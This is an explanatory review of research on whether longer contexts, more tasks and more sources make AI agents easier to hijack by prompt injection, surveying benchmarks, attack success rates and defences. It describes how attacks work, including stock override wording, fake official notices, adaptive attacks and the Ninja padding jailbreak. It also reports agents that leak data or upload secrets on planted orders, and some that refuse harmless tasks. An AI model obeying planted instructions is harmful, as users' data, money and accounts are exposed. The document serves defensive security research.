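# Does task breadth and parallel load make AI agents easier to hijack?

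## How an agent is hijacked and what counts as load

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading what they return until it finishes a task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that, unlike a model that turns one input into one output, an agent keeps state between turns, follows a plan and changes things outside itself. Agents also read much material that neither their users nor their developers wrote.

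In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file to redirect the model from the user's task. The attacker has hijacked the agent if it then acts on the attacker's goal, either instead of the user's or alongside it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an emailed injection could extract sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

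Agents now take on longer and more varied jobs, and many people suspect that a busier agent is easier to hijack. Testing this requires careful definitions of both "busier" and "easier."

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in one message, to sort an inbox, book a trip to Lisbon and summarise ten web pages. One of the pages contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any model reading it to email the user's passport scan to an outside address.

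A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Everything the assistant needs for the job must fit in it: the maker's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and the emails, fares and pages the assistant has fetched.

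In the notation of He and colleagues, the context at step t is

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}),

where T_u is the user's task, each A is an earlier action by the agent and each O is the set of results, or observations, that came back. The model produces its next action, A_t, from H_t. An action can include tool calls. Ordinary software runs those calls and appends the results to the context as O_t, and the model goes again. When it produces an action with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user gets an answer.

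An attacker who controls the tenth page controls part of one O, but has no access to the user's message or the model. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional agent appends every tool result to its context and discards none, so the model processes the planted paragraph again at every later step. If the assistant reads the pages before it books the trip, the paragraph is still in the context during the booking.

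### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, an older attack, also passes off data as commands. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes this to the way models predict the next token from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. On this account, the flaw may never go away completely.

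Chat systems wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and developers train models to treat tool output as information rather than as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn to tell roles apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. Then they put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags. Style outweighed the tags for the passages written like the model's own reasoning, to which the probe gave an 85% probability of "reasoning" and 2% of "user".

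That case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the same pattern appeared in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A planted paragraph that sounds like the user is therefore more likely to work than you would expect from its "tool output" label. Nobody has a dependable fix, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, doesn't expect one any time soon.

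### Why jailbreak results do not carry over

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to get it to comply with a request its makers trained it to refuse. People often call this prompt injection too, but Willison, who coined that term in 2022, has long objected that injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's rules, usually with a request that is objectionable on its face, such as one for a napalm recipe. In an injection, the user is the victim and the request may be ordinary. An email assistant routinely forwards sales figures, for example, and an injected request to do so is wrong only because of who made it. Training a model to refuse napalm recipes therefore does little to stop injections, and Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may miss the email request.

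A model can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b complied with at most 4% of harmful chat requests, whether they were plain or used standard jailbreaks, but a standard injection hidden in a web page got it to upload a file of secrets in 26% of attempts. Some attacks work in both settings, however. The team's own attack, which imitates the model's chain of reasoning, succeeded about 60% of the time in each. Some of the experiments on very long prompts test jailbreaks, so their results only hint at how prompt length affects hijacking until someone repeats them with the hostile text inside a tool's output.

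### Five kinds of load

Load is how much an agent handles in one run. There are five kinds, and each can rise while the others stay roughly constant.

| Kind of load | In the example | How to raise it mostly by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | All the tokens from the emails, fares and pages | Pad one document with harmless text |
| Simultaneous tasks | Three: inbox, trip, summaries | Put several short questions into one prompt |
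| Sources read | Every email sender, plus ten websites | Swap one long page for ten short ones of the same total length |
| Steps taken | A dozen or more rounds of the loop | Fetch the same pages one at a time instead of in one call |
| Agents involved | One, or more if it hands out parts of the job | Split the same job among several agents |

Ordinary work raises most of these together. An eleventh page, for example, adds tokens, a source and probably a step. If hijacks then become more common, the total doesn't show which increase was responsible, and the remedies differ. Trimming documents would help if length were the cause, but it would do little if the cause were the mixing of tasks, in which case separate sessions might help a lot. To isolate length, experimenters therefore add filler, which is harmless text that changes only the size of the prompt. To isolate the number of tasks,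 they use batch prompting, which puts several separate questions in one prompt, and they must keep the token count steady.

Breadth can also mean the latitude an instruction gives an agent, which none of the five counts captures. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page of advice for users, warns that a very broad instruction, such as to review one's email and take whatever action is needed, can make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. In OpenAI's example, a user tells an agent to respond generally to the night's emails, and one of them tricks it into finding and sharing bank statements. An agent with a single vague job has one task and a lot of latitude, while the Lisbon assistant has three tasks and almost no latitude, at least for the page summaries. OpenAI's advice is plausible, but the page gives no measurements to support it.

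### Exposure, susceptibility and damage

One way more load could make hijacking worse is by raising exposure, which is how often the agent encounters planted material during a run. An assistant that reads ten pages is more likely to reach a poisoned one than an assistant that reads a single page, even if both would respond to it identically. Nobody disputes that the chance of exposure rises with the number of pages read, since this is simple arithmetic.

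Susceptibility per encounter is the chance that the agent obeys a planted instruction once it has read it. Load could raise or lower this chance. Three jobs and a full context might give the user's request less influence over the next action, or they might bury the attacker's paragraph among thousands of other words. People who ask whether a loaded agent is easier to hijack usually mean this chance, but even if load doesn't change it, busy agents could be hijacked more often because they read more planted instructions.

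Giving an agent more tasks can also increase the damage one hijack does. David C sets the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an assistant only summarises pages, a hijacker can only corrupt the summary. The Lisbon assistant also has access to the user's mail and a means of payment, because its other two jobs need them, so instructions planted on an unrelated page could make it misuse both. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that the company's browser agent becomes a higher-value target as it takes over more of a user's work.

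Under Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison endorses with some reservations, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. The Lisbon assistant has all three. If its only job were the page summaries, it could manage with one.

### What an attack success rate measures

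Experiments measure attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later experiments on agents.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, the model receives one tool result that already contains the attacker's instruction, such as a review of a doctor that includes an order to book an appointment. The test measures how often the model carries out the instruction, and an agent built on GPT-4 did so in 24% of cases. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to testing a working assistant, because the agent has to choose its own tool calls. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and originally had 629 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal. After each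 run, a program checks the environment to see whether, for example, money was transferred or an email was sent. The suite now has over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

The hijacking rate depends heavily on how the attacker words the injected instruction. When Zhan and colleagues began each instruction with a stock sentence telling the model to disregard everything else, GPT-4's rate rose from 24% to 47%, while Claude 2's fell from 11% to 3%. In AgentDojo, picking the best of four phrasings for each case raised the rate by about ten percentage points, and addressing GPT-4o as "Claude" cut it from 46% to 24%.

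Those changes take little effort. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly based on how the target responds, are far more effective. Willison describes a 2025 study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested such attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A study by He and colleagues adapted the same method and measured attack success rates of 29.5% to 82.0% against defences that had excelled against fixed attacks. Their adaptive attacker knows the defence and the user's task and can watch the agent's outputs, which the researchers consider unlikely in the real world. An attacker who poisoned the tenth page would know none of this and would have to write something that works on many agents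 at once.

An attack's success rate depends on both the model and the attacker. A study of load therefore has to either keep the attack fixed or let the attacker tune it equally hard under light and heavy load. The two designs can give different results, because an attack tuned on short prompts may fail on long ones even when a few hours of rewording would make it work.

A raw attack success rate can also mislead because some outcomes an attacker wants happen without an attack. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) first ran the test cases in *LongPIBench*, a benchmark of long documents, without any attack. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes that an attacker would have wanted approved, and it also approved 27% when a simple injection was added.

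An agent's competence also affects its measured attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest this is because weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. Heavy load makes agents less capable. Wen and colleagues found that undefended agents completed 44% of short tasks and 19% of long ones. An agent that can no longer finish its user's task may not finish the attacker's either, so its attack success rate could drop without the agent becoming more resistant.

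### What the early benchmarks left open

InjecAgent tests a model right after it reads a single tool result, so it reveals little about load. Liu and colleagues count AgentDojo among benchmarks whose inputs run from tens to a few hundred tokens, but the AgentDojo paper describes tasks with up to 7,000 tokens of data, another 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions and up to 18 tool calls. That is still modest compared with an academic paper, which can exceed 10,000 tokens by itself. Tests outside agent settings have often used shorter inputs. *MINE* (2026) puts the usual context at 100 to 300 words, and extends 694 existing test cases to about 4,000 words each to compare the same question at both lengths.

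AgentDojo's tasks vary in size, but longer tasks also tend to differ in other ways, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. A breakdown by Wen and colleagues illustrates the problem. In runs of four tool calls, an instruction planted in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, against 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. In runs of only two calls, an instruction in the first result succeeded 16% of the time. Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model processing the same instruction again at each step. That may well explain part of it, but a hijacked agent also makes extra calls to carry out the attacker's task. If the run lengths include those calls, part of the link between length and success arises because successful attacks make runs longer. The zero for the fourth call would then be close to automatic, because an agent that obeyed an instruction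 there would have made another call, and the run would no longer count as a four-call run.

AgentDojo also gives the agent one user task at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this leaves out users who set several tasks over time without clearing the context. In that case, an attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs. LongPIBench has the long documents that AgentDojo lacks, but it feeds each one to the model in a single pass, with no tools to call and no later steps.

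## Four views of what load does

People who study agent security explain the effect of load in four ways. Some think a larger input weakens a model's resistance, and others think load mostly gives attackers more chances. A third view is that the effect depends on which agent reads the hostile text and what that agent can do. A fourth is that the model's training matters more than its load. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both offer arguments for more than one.

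### Dilution: a larger input weakens resistance

A planted instruction competes with the user's request and with whatever the model has learned about ignoring commands in tool output. Liu and colleagues, who built LongPIBench, point out that in a long document the injection makes up only a small part of the input, so a defence that reacts to signs of an attack has a weaker signal. They call this context dilution. The user's request may also be tens of thousands of tokens back when the model chooses its next action, with the planted paragraph much closer.

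One objection is that length should dilute the attack as well. But resistance to the attack may weaken first, because following instructions is a language model's ordinary behaviour, while resistance is an exception that developers train in and test mostly on short inputs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, make the fullest case for dilution, although they write about jailbreaks and the number of tasks. Developers align models partly by rewarding better answers over worse ones, and refusing a lone harmful question scores clearly higher than answering it. If the same question arrives with six harmless ones, a reply that answers all seven is helpful on most of the prompt, so the difference in reward shrinks. They call this alignment signal weakening.

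They describe a related change inside the model, called refusal signal dilution. The model's activations still mark the harmful question where it appears, but that signal fades by the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. They argue that length can't explain this, because a short batch is enough to cause it.

By analogy, an agent given many legitimate requests would be less likely to single out an illegitimate one. This analogy is still a conjecture, and Liu and colleagues offer dilution only as a plausible mechanism.

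### Repeated chances: one success is enough

This argument works even if the model never gets weaker. Let p be the susceptibility per encounter and n the number of planted instructions the agent reads. If the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single encounter hijacks the agent, is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters and a 63% chance in a hundred. Anthropic, writing about its browser extension, says that a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk and that every page an agent visits is a potential route for attack. OpenAI says the places where its browser agent may encounter hostile text are "effectively unbounded", since they include attachments, calendar invites and shared documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent may process dozens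 of tool outputs in one task, and an attacker could control any of them.

Most pages are harmless, so n is far smaller than the number of pages. If one page in a thousand carries an injection and p is still 1%, an agent would be hijacked about once every 100,000 pages, which may not worry its user much. But a company whose agents read ten million pages a day would see about a hundred hijacks in that time.

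Attackers also seem to keep finding attacks that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded against every model, and their successes against each one rose roughly in proportion to their attempts.

Wen and colleagues count each later step as another chance for a planted paragraph to hijack the agent, because the paragraph stays in the context. A long job would then be riskier even if the agent reads nothing new. This version depends more heavily on the steps being independent, but whatever made a model ignore the paragraph at one step probably still applies at the next.

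### Division of work: who reads, and what the reader can do

On this view, the amount of work an agent does matters less than whether it both reads untrusted text and has powerful tools. An agent that does everything itself has to combine the two. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion in its advice on designing agents. It argues that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which input filters may miss, so designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do.

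A design called CaMeL takes this furthest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools may run. The second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in values. A planted paragraph can corrupt a value but can't add a tool call to the program. The size of the inbox should therefore make little difference to the first model, which never reads the emails.

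Dividing work among agents can also create openings for attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one that they call boundary laundering. An orchestrator pastes a subagent's summary into its message to an email agent, which treats the whole message as its user's instructions, including any sentence an attacker planted in the summary. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) adds that messages between agents are channels for attack, and that one compromised agent can bring down the whole system.

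Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, object to a different kind of division, in which a strong orchestrator relies on a cheaper model to read for it. Based on tests with forged records, they argue that such a system is about as safe as the cheaper model, because the orchestrator no longer sees the details that would expose the forgery.

Wang and Mannby's advice to have the strongest model look at the evidence conflicts with CaMeL's design, which keeps the evidence from the planning model. Each approach helps against a different attack. If the planner never reads the emails, instructions in them can't hijack it, but it also can't spot a forged invoice.

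### Training: the model matters more than its load

Developers can train models to resist injections. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. OpenAI trains its browser agent against the most effective attacks that its automated attacker finds, which it says "burns in" resistance. If resistance is a trained skill, it should vary much more between models than between light and heavy loads.

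Some models are much easier to hijack than others. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to robustness, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, found a wider gap between models when they planted an injection with fixed wording in the material that agents read during long jobs. On coding jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 67% of the injections it read, GPT-5.6 obeyed 0.6%, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 obeyed none. Even if heavy load doubled GPT-5.6's rate, it would reach only 1.2%. Wang and Mannby report that plain injected instructions failed everywhere they tried them.

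These near-zero rates apply to plain, familiar wordings. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against the older GPT-4o, then used it against GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 33% of 30 test cases, while three stock templates planted in the same places never worked. GPT-5.6 did much worse on LongPIBench, where it followed 61% of injections disguised as official notices. Choosing a well-trained model is still probably the largest single improvement available against crude attacks, but a low success rate for those attacks is little evidence that the model resists better ones.

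### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

All four views could be true at once. Dilution would raise p as load grows, while more sources and steps would raise n. Training would set the starting level of p. The division of work would determine which agent's p applies and how much damage a hijack can do.

The main disagreement is over whether load changes p for a given model and attack. One result from Guo and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the dilution view. They gave coding agents either a single task or several combined into one job, and counted only injections that the agent had read. Attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time in single tasks, 12.2% in jobs of two or three tasks and 10.7% in jobs of four or five. This shows that busier agents aren't always easier to hijack, but it doesn't prove that extra work protects them, because the combined jobs differed from the single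 tasks in more than the number of tasks.

The step-counting version of the repeated-chances view has a similar problem. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line jobs. Models whose runs were longer when nobody attacked them were hijacked more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. But within any one model, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero. If every extra step gave the attacker a real new chance, a model's longer runs should be hijacked more often than its shorter ones. Models that are easier to hijack may instead tend to have longer runs for some other reason. These results concern run length, so they don't count against the simpler claim that reading more poisoned sources is riskier.

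Kim and colleagues trained two models on batched prompts, which nearly eliminated the weakness they had found. Supporters of dilution and of training could therefore agree that load exposes gaps in training. They would still disagree about whether developers can close those gaps in advance for every mixture of tasks, documents and tools that users create.

### What each view predicts for the Lisbon assistant

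Suppose the assistant starts with only the inbox to sort, and one of its 200 emails contains an injection. The table shows what each view predicts when one thing changes at a time.

| View | The inbox doubles to 400 emails | The user adds the Lisbon booking | A cheaper subagent reads the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Hijacking becomes more likely, even if every new email is harmless | More likely, even at the same total length | Less likely, because the orchestrator has a shorter context and the subagent has one job |
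| Repeated chances | More likely if the new emails include injections or add steps after the assistant reads one | More likely, because the booking adds travel sites and steps | Little change, because an agent still reads the injection, though its report is one more channel |
| Division of work | Little change, because the same agent reads with the same tools | A similar chance but more damage, because the agent can now spend money | Safer if the subagent has no tools and returns only fixed fields; riskier if the orchestrator trusts its free-form report |
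| Training | Little change | Little change if training covered mixed jobs | More likely if the cheaper model resists less |

Two variations would separate the views more clearly. The first would add 200 harmless emails while keeping the single injection and the number of steps fixed. Only the dilution view predicts more hijacks in that case. The second would run the subagent on either a cheap model or a copy of the orchestrator's own model, with the same tools and the same way of reporting back. If only the cheap model led to more hijacks, the cause would be the use of a weaker model to read the content rather than the handover.

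### The disputed questions

Six questions remain in dispute:

1. Does length alone make a model easier to hijack? Evidence from neighbouring problems is mixed. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested how often agents refuse requests as padding grows. In one case the refusal rate climbed to nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of random padding, but on harmful tasks it sometimes dipped slightly with up to 50,000.

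2. Do attacks built for long contexts keep getting stronger as the context grows? *Divide and Inject* (2026) studies injections that an agent must piece together from fragments. The average success rate rose from 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler to 61.4% with 8,000, then slipped to 60.8% with 16,000.

3. Do simultaneous tasks weaken a model by more than the length they add? Kim and colleagues say yes for jailbreaks, while the combined coding jobs of Guo and colleagues point the other way for injections.

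4. How does risk accumulate over steps and sources? In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), 67% of successful attacks came from the first tool result, which fits the breakdown by Wen and colleagues, but the tasks were too short for agents to reach the deepest positions. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the reading order of four sources over 1,440 runs, order made little difference.

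5. Does delegation protect an agent or expose it? The answer may depend on whether the attacker plants an order or a false fact, and on what the subagent can pass back.

6. How long do defences last once attackers adapt? *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) is pessimistic. Its tests used pairs of ordinary-looking business emails that differed in a single clause, and injection detectors did little better than chance at telling them apart. One model with special training against injections became more likely to send information when the user had authorised it only to read.

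## Does a longer context make a model obey an injected instruction?

Tests that change only the length of the input find little or no effect on how often unprotected models obey an injected instruction, even though models do most tasks worse when the input is long. Length matters more when a model has a protection, such as a warning at the top of the prompt, because a longer input weakens that protection. Some agents also become so much less competent with long inputs that they fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

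### How models get worse on long inputs

Earlier models used facts at the start or end of a long prompt more reliably than facts in the middle. Researchers named this pattern "lost in the middle", and *The Compliance Gap* (2026) traces it to work published in 2024. The pattern looked like a retrieval problem, in which the model failed to find the right passage.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve everything relevant, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, though the inputs were well within the lengths the models' makers claimed to support. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Performance improved when the model recited the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long-context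 task into a short-context one.

One possible cause is competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights in a single attention step add up to one, so every extra token takes a share. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. A 1,000-token system prompt makes up half of a 2,000-token context but only 1% of a 100,000-token one. The paper argues that the prompt's influence shrinks accordingly, but does not measure this.

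A little arithmetic supports the earlier objection that length should dilute the attack too. In a simplified attention step, let the system prompt have a score of a, the planted instruction a score of c, and each of n filler tokens a score of b. The weights are then

w_system = e^a / (e^a + e^c + n·e^b)

w_planted = e^c / (e^a + e^c + n·e^b).

More filler lowers both weights, but their ratio, e^(a−c), doesn't depend on n. Real models have many layers, each with many attention steps, so this proves little about any particular model. It does show that dilution alone isn't enough to favour the attacker.

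Distance could be that ingredient, because the user's request may be far back in the context by the time the model acts. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that many turns may separate a rule from a conflicting instruction in real conversations. The padding experiments in *When Refusals Fail* also suggest that distance matters. Two agents lost competence faster when the filler came between the task and their first action than when it came before the task.

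Content also affects compliance, sometimes more than position does. *The Compliance Gap* found that models followed identical instructions 26% of the time when these appeared in a tool description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. But what an instruction asked for explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it appeared. *IHDec* (2026) examined chats in which the user's demands conflict with the system prompt. Models followed the system prompt more often when researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with neutral ones, and most often when the replacements came from a version of the chat without the conflicting demands. This is probably because models copy patterns in their own past replies. The content of a long history can therefore make a model less likely to follow a rule, even if the length itself is harmless.

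### Attacks on long documents

LongPIBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, provides the most extensive results on injections in long documents. It has four tasks: reviewing an academic paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread and drafting a reply. For each task, the team used GPT-5 to write 100 synthetic documents section by section, so that they would be long but coherent. They also added real documents, including rejected conference submissions and emails from the energy company Enron.

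Depending on the task, the attacker's main goal is a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval for the code, or an attacker's link in the email summary. The simplest attack is one sentence asking for that result. Four others add familiar tricks, such as claiming that the original task is already complete or telling the model to ignore previous instructions. A sixth, which the team calls authority spoofing, imitates an official notice from someone like the conference organisers.

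The main comparison covers eight models, six of them small open ones. The table shows attack success rates for three of the eight, first for the bare sentence and then for the fake notice.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% / 100% | 48% / 82% | 59% / 79% |
| Résumé screening | 100% / 100% | 12% / 76% | 18% / 98% |
| Email summary | 21% / 70% | 1% / 69% | 0% / 68% |
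| Code review | 34% / 87% | 27% / 89% | 30% / 86% |

GPT-4o inserted the link 1% of the time for a bare request and 69% of the time for a fake notice. The documents are equally long in both halves of each cell, so the difference comes from the wording rather than the length. Automated attacks that use a model's internals to search for effective text had even higher success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark's default model, with 81% on emails and 92% on code.

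Newer models remain vulnerable to the fake notice. Averaged over the four tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% of the time against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Without any attack, the two models produced the attacker's preferred result 8% and 10% of the time, respectively.

The position of the injection mattered in some tasks. A fake notice on the first line of a code change succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. In emails the figures were 62%, 71% and 70%. Injections in the middle worked about as well as those at the end, which "lost in the middle" would not predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier harmless instructions are less likely to override an injection that comes late. Position made little or no difference in papers and résumés, but almost every attack on those succeeded.

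These results show that injections work in long documents, but not that length is the reason. The same paper reports success rates against an undefended model of 28%, 61% and 67% on three benchmarks with shorter inputs, and 98% on its own benchmark. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in what the attacker wants, so length may not explain the gap. For instance, an injection that asks an AI reviewer for a high score only changes an answer the model was going to give anyway, while many attacks on agents require a separate action.

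### Changing only the length

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test on paper review. They kept the paper, system prompt, attack and model the same, but gave the model either the abstract, the abstract and two randomly chosen sections, or the whole paper. They also adjusted the request slightly, to ask for a judgement based only on the sections supplied. With no defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the abstract alone, 93% with the two added sections and 98% with the whole paper.

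The last figure is doubtful because all seven values in the row for full papers are identical to the benchmark's averages over all four tasks, which the paper lists elsewhere. For paper review alone, the paper gives 100% with no defence, so the real increase may be eight percentage points rather than six. If each figure comes from 100 papers, as elsewhere in the benchmark, the 95% confidence interval around 92% runs from about 85% to 96%, so a rise to 98% could be due to chance, but a rise to 100% probably isn't.

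The effect of length is small in either case. The attack already worked on 92% of abstracts, which are about as short as the inputs in the older benchmarks, so most of the difference between those benchmarks and LongPIBench must come from something other than length.

*MINE* makes a larger matched comparison, running the same five kinds of attack on 694 questions at two passage lengths. The longer passages add 1,500 to 2,000 words of model-written text on the same topic before and after the sentence containing the answer, without giving the answer away.

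| Test with no defence | Model | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, paper review | Benchmark's default | 92% | 98% (or 100%) |
| *MINE*, average of five attacks | Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| *MINE*, average of five attacks | Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| *MINE*, average of five attacks | Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

Many of these rates were already too high to rise much, but the bare instruction's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B had plenty of room and went only from 37% to 38%. On Qwen3-30B it fell from 58% to 51%. The clearest exception was an attack that uses formatting characters to break out of the surrounding text, whose success rate on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 43% to 58%. Longer passages hurt performance on the user's task more than they helped the attacker. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B answered 23% of the users' questions correctly with short passages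 and 9% with long ones, while it obeyed the attacker equally often.

When the prompt included a warning before the passage not to follow instructions in the data, however, *MINE* reports that attack success rose from 43% on short inputs to 81% on long ones. The paper attributes this to dilution. But when the user's question was repeated after the passage instead, the same fixed attacks succeeded slightly less often on long inputs than on short ones, with an average drop of four to nine percentage points for each model. Dilution alone should have weakened both reminders. Distance seems to explain the difference better, because only the warning ended up thousands of words from the answer. The reminders were also worded differently, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

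There is less evidence from working agents, but it points the same way as the undefended results. Guo and colleagues compared the lengths of 15 files in coding projects with how often GPT-5.4 obeyed injections planted in them. Injections in longer files succeeded slightly less often (correlation −0.34), but with so few files this could easily be chance (p = 0.22). *Divide and Inject* found that adding 8,000 tokens of filler did not raise the success rate of complete injected instructions, which went from 29% to 25%.

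### When lost ability looks like safety

Contexts of a few thousand words are short for an agent that works all day. *When Refusals Fail* tested contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, although with harmful requests from users rather than injections. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, along with harmless versions of those tasks. The researchers chose the easiest version of the benchmark, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that agents would rarely fail because they couldn't plan the task.

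The researchers used four kinds of filler: random tokens, fiction unrelated to the task, encyclopaedia and textbook material related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. They put the filler either before or after the task description. A program scored how much of each task the agent completed, and another model judged whether the agent had refused.

The four models behaved very differently when random filler followed the task:

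- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast started by refusing about 80% of harmful tasks, and its refusals fell as the filler grew. Its score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, a tenth of its advertised limit.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 held up best, losing about ten percentage points on harmless tasks, though its refusals jumped as the filler approached its maximum context.
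- GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract reports a drop to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes the rate at that length as half the original, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell in both accounts, and the size of the drop matters less because by then the agent couldn't do even the harmless tasks.

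The kind of filler also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best with unrelated fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, even though the prompt told it to ignore them. Token count alone therefore doesn't predict how much a context will hurt performance.

Because a less capable agent can fail at the attacker's job too, the attack success rate is a product of two factors:

P(success) = P(obeys) × P(completes the job, given that it obeys).

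Suppose an agent obeys half of all injections and can complete 80% of the tasks they describe, so the attack success rate is 40%. If a long context raises obedience to 80% but halves the share of tasks the agent can complete to 40%, the attack success rate falls to 32%. The agent would look safer in a test even though it obeys injections more often.

The GPT-4.1-nano results fit this formula. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which alone would cut its score by roughly a third. If its ability also halved, about a third of the original score would remain, which matches the threefold drop the paper reports. This check is rough because agents could earn partial credit for unfinished tasks, but it suggests that lost ability lowered the score at least as much as refusals did.

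A refusal isn't always a sign of caution. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and Grok 4 Fast sometimes refused harmless tasks. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call, when it might already have gathered the information an attacker wanted.

How much an agent's incompetence protects against an attack depends on what the attacker wants. The agent must still be working properly to make several tool calls in the right order, but it needs almost no ability to give a paper an inflated rating. This may be why longer contexts lowered scores so much on AgentHarm but hardly at all in the document tests. The accidental protection will disappear as developers make agents more reliable over long contexts.

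### The Ninja attack

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that length itself is dangerous. Earlier research had found that models were easier to jailbreak as browser agents than as chatbots, but it was unclear whether the cause was the agent's role or its long context. Shah and colleagues designed an attack called Ninja to find out.

Ninja picks out up to five keywords from a harmful request. A language model then writes harmless educational passages about those words until the text reaches a chosen length. The final prompt puts the harmful request first and the passages after it. Because the passages are harmless, they give a content filter little to detect.

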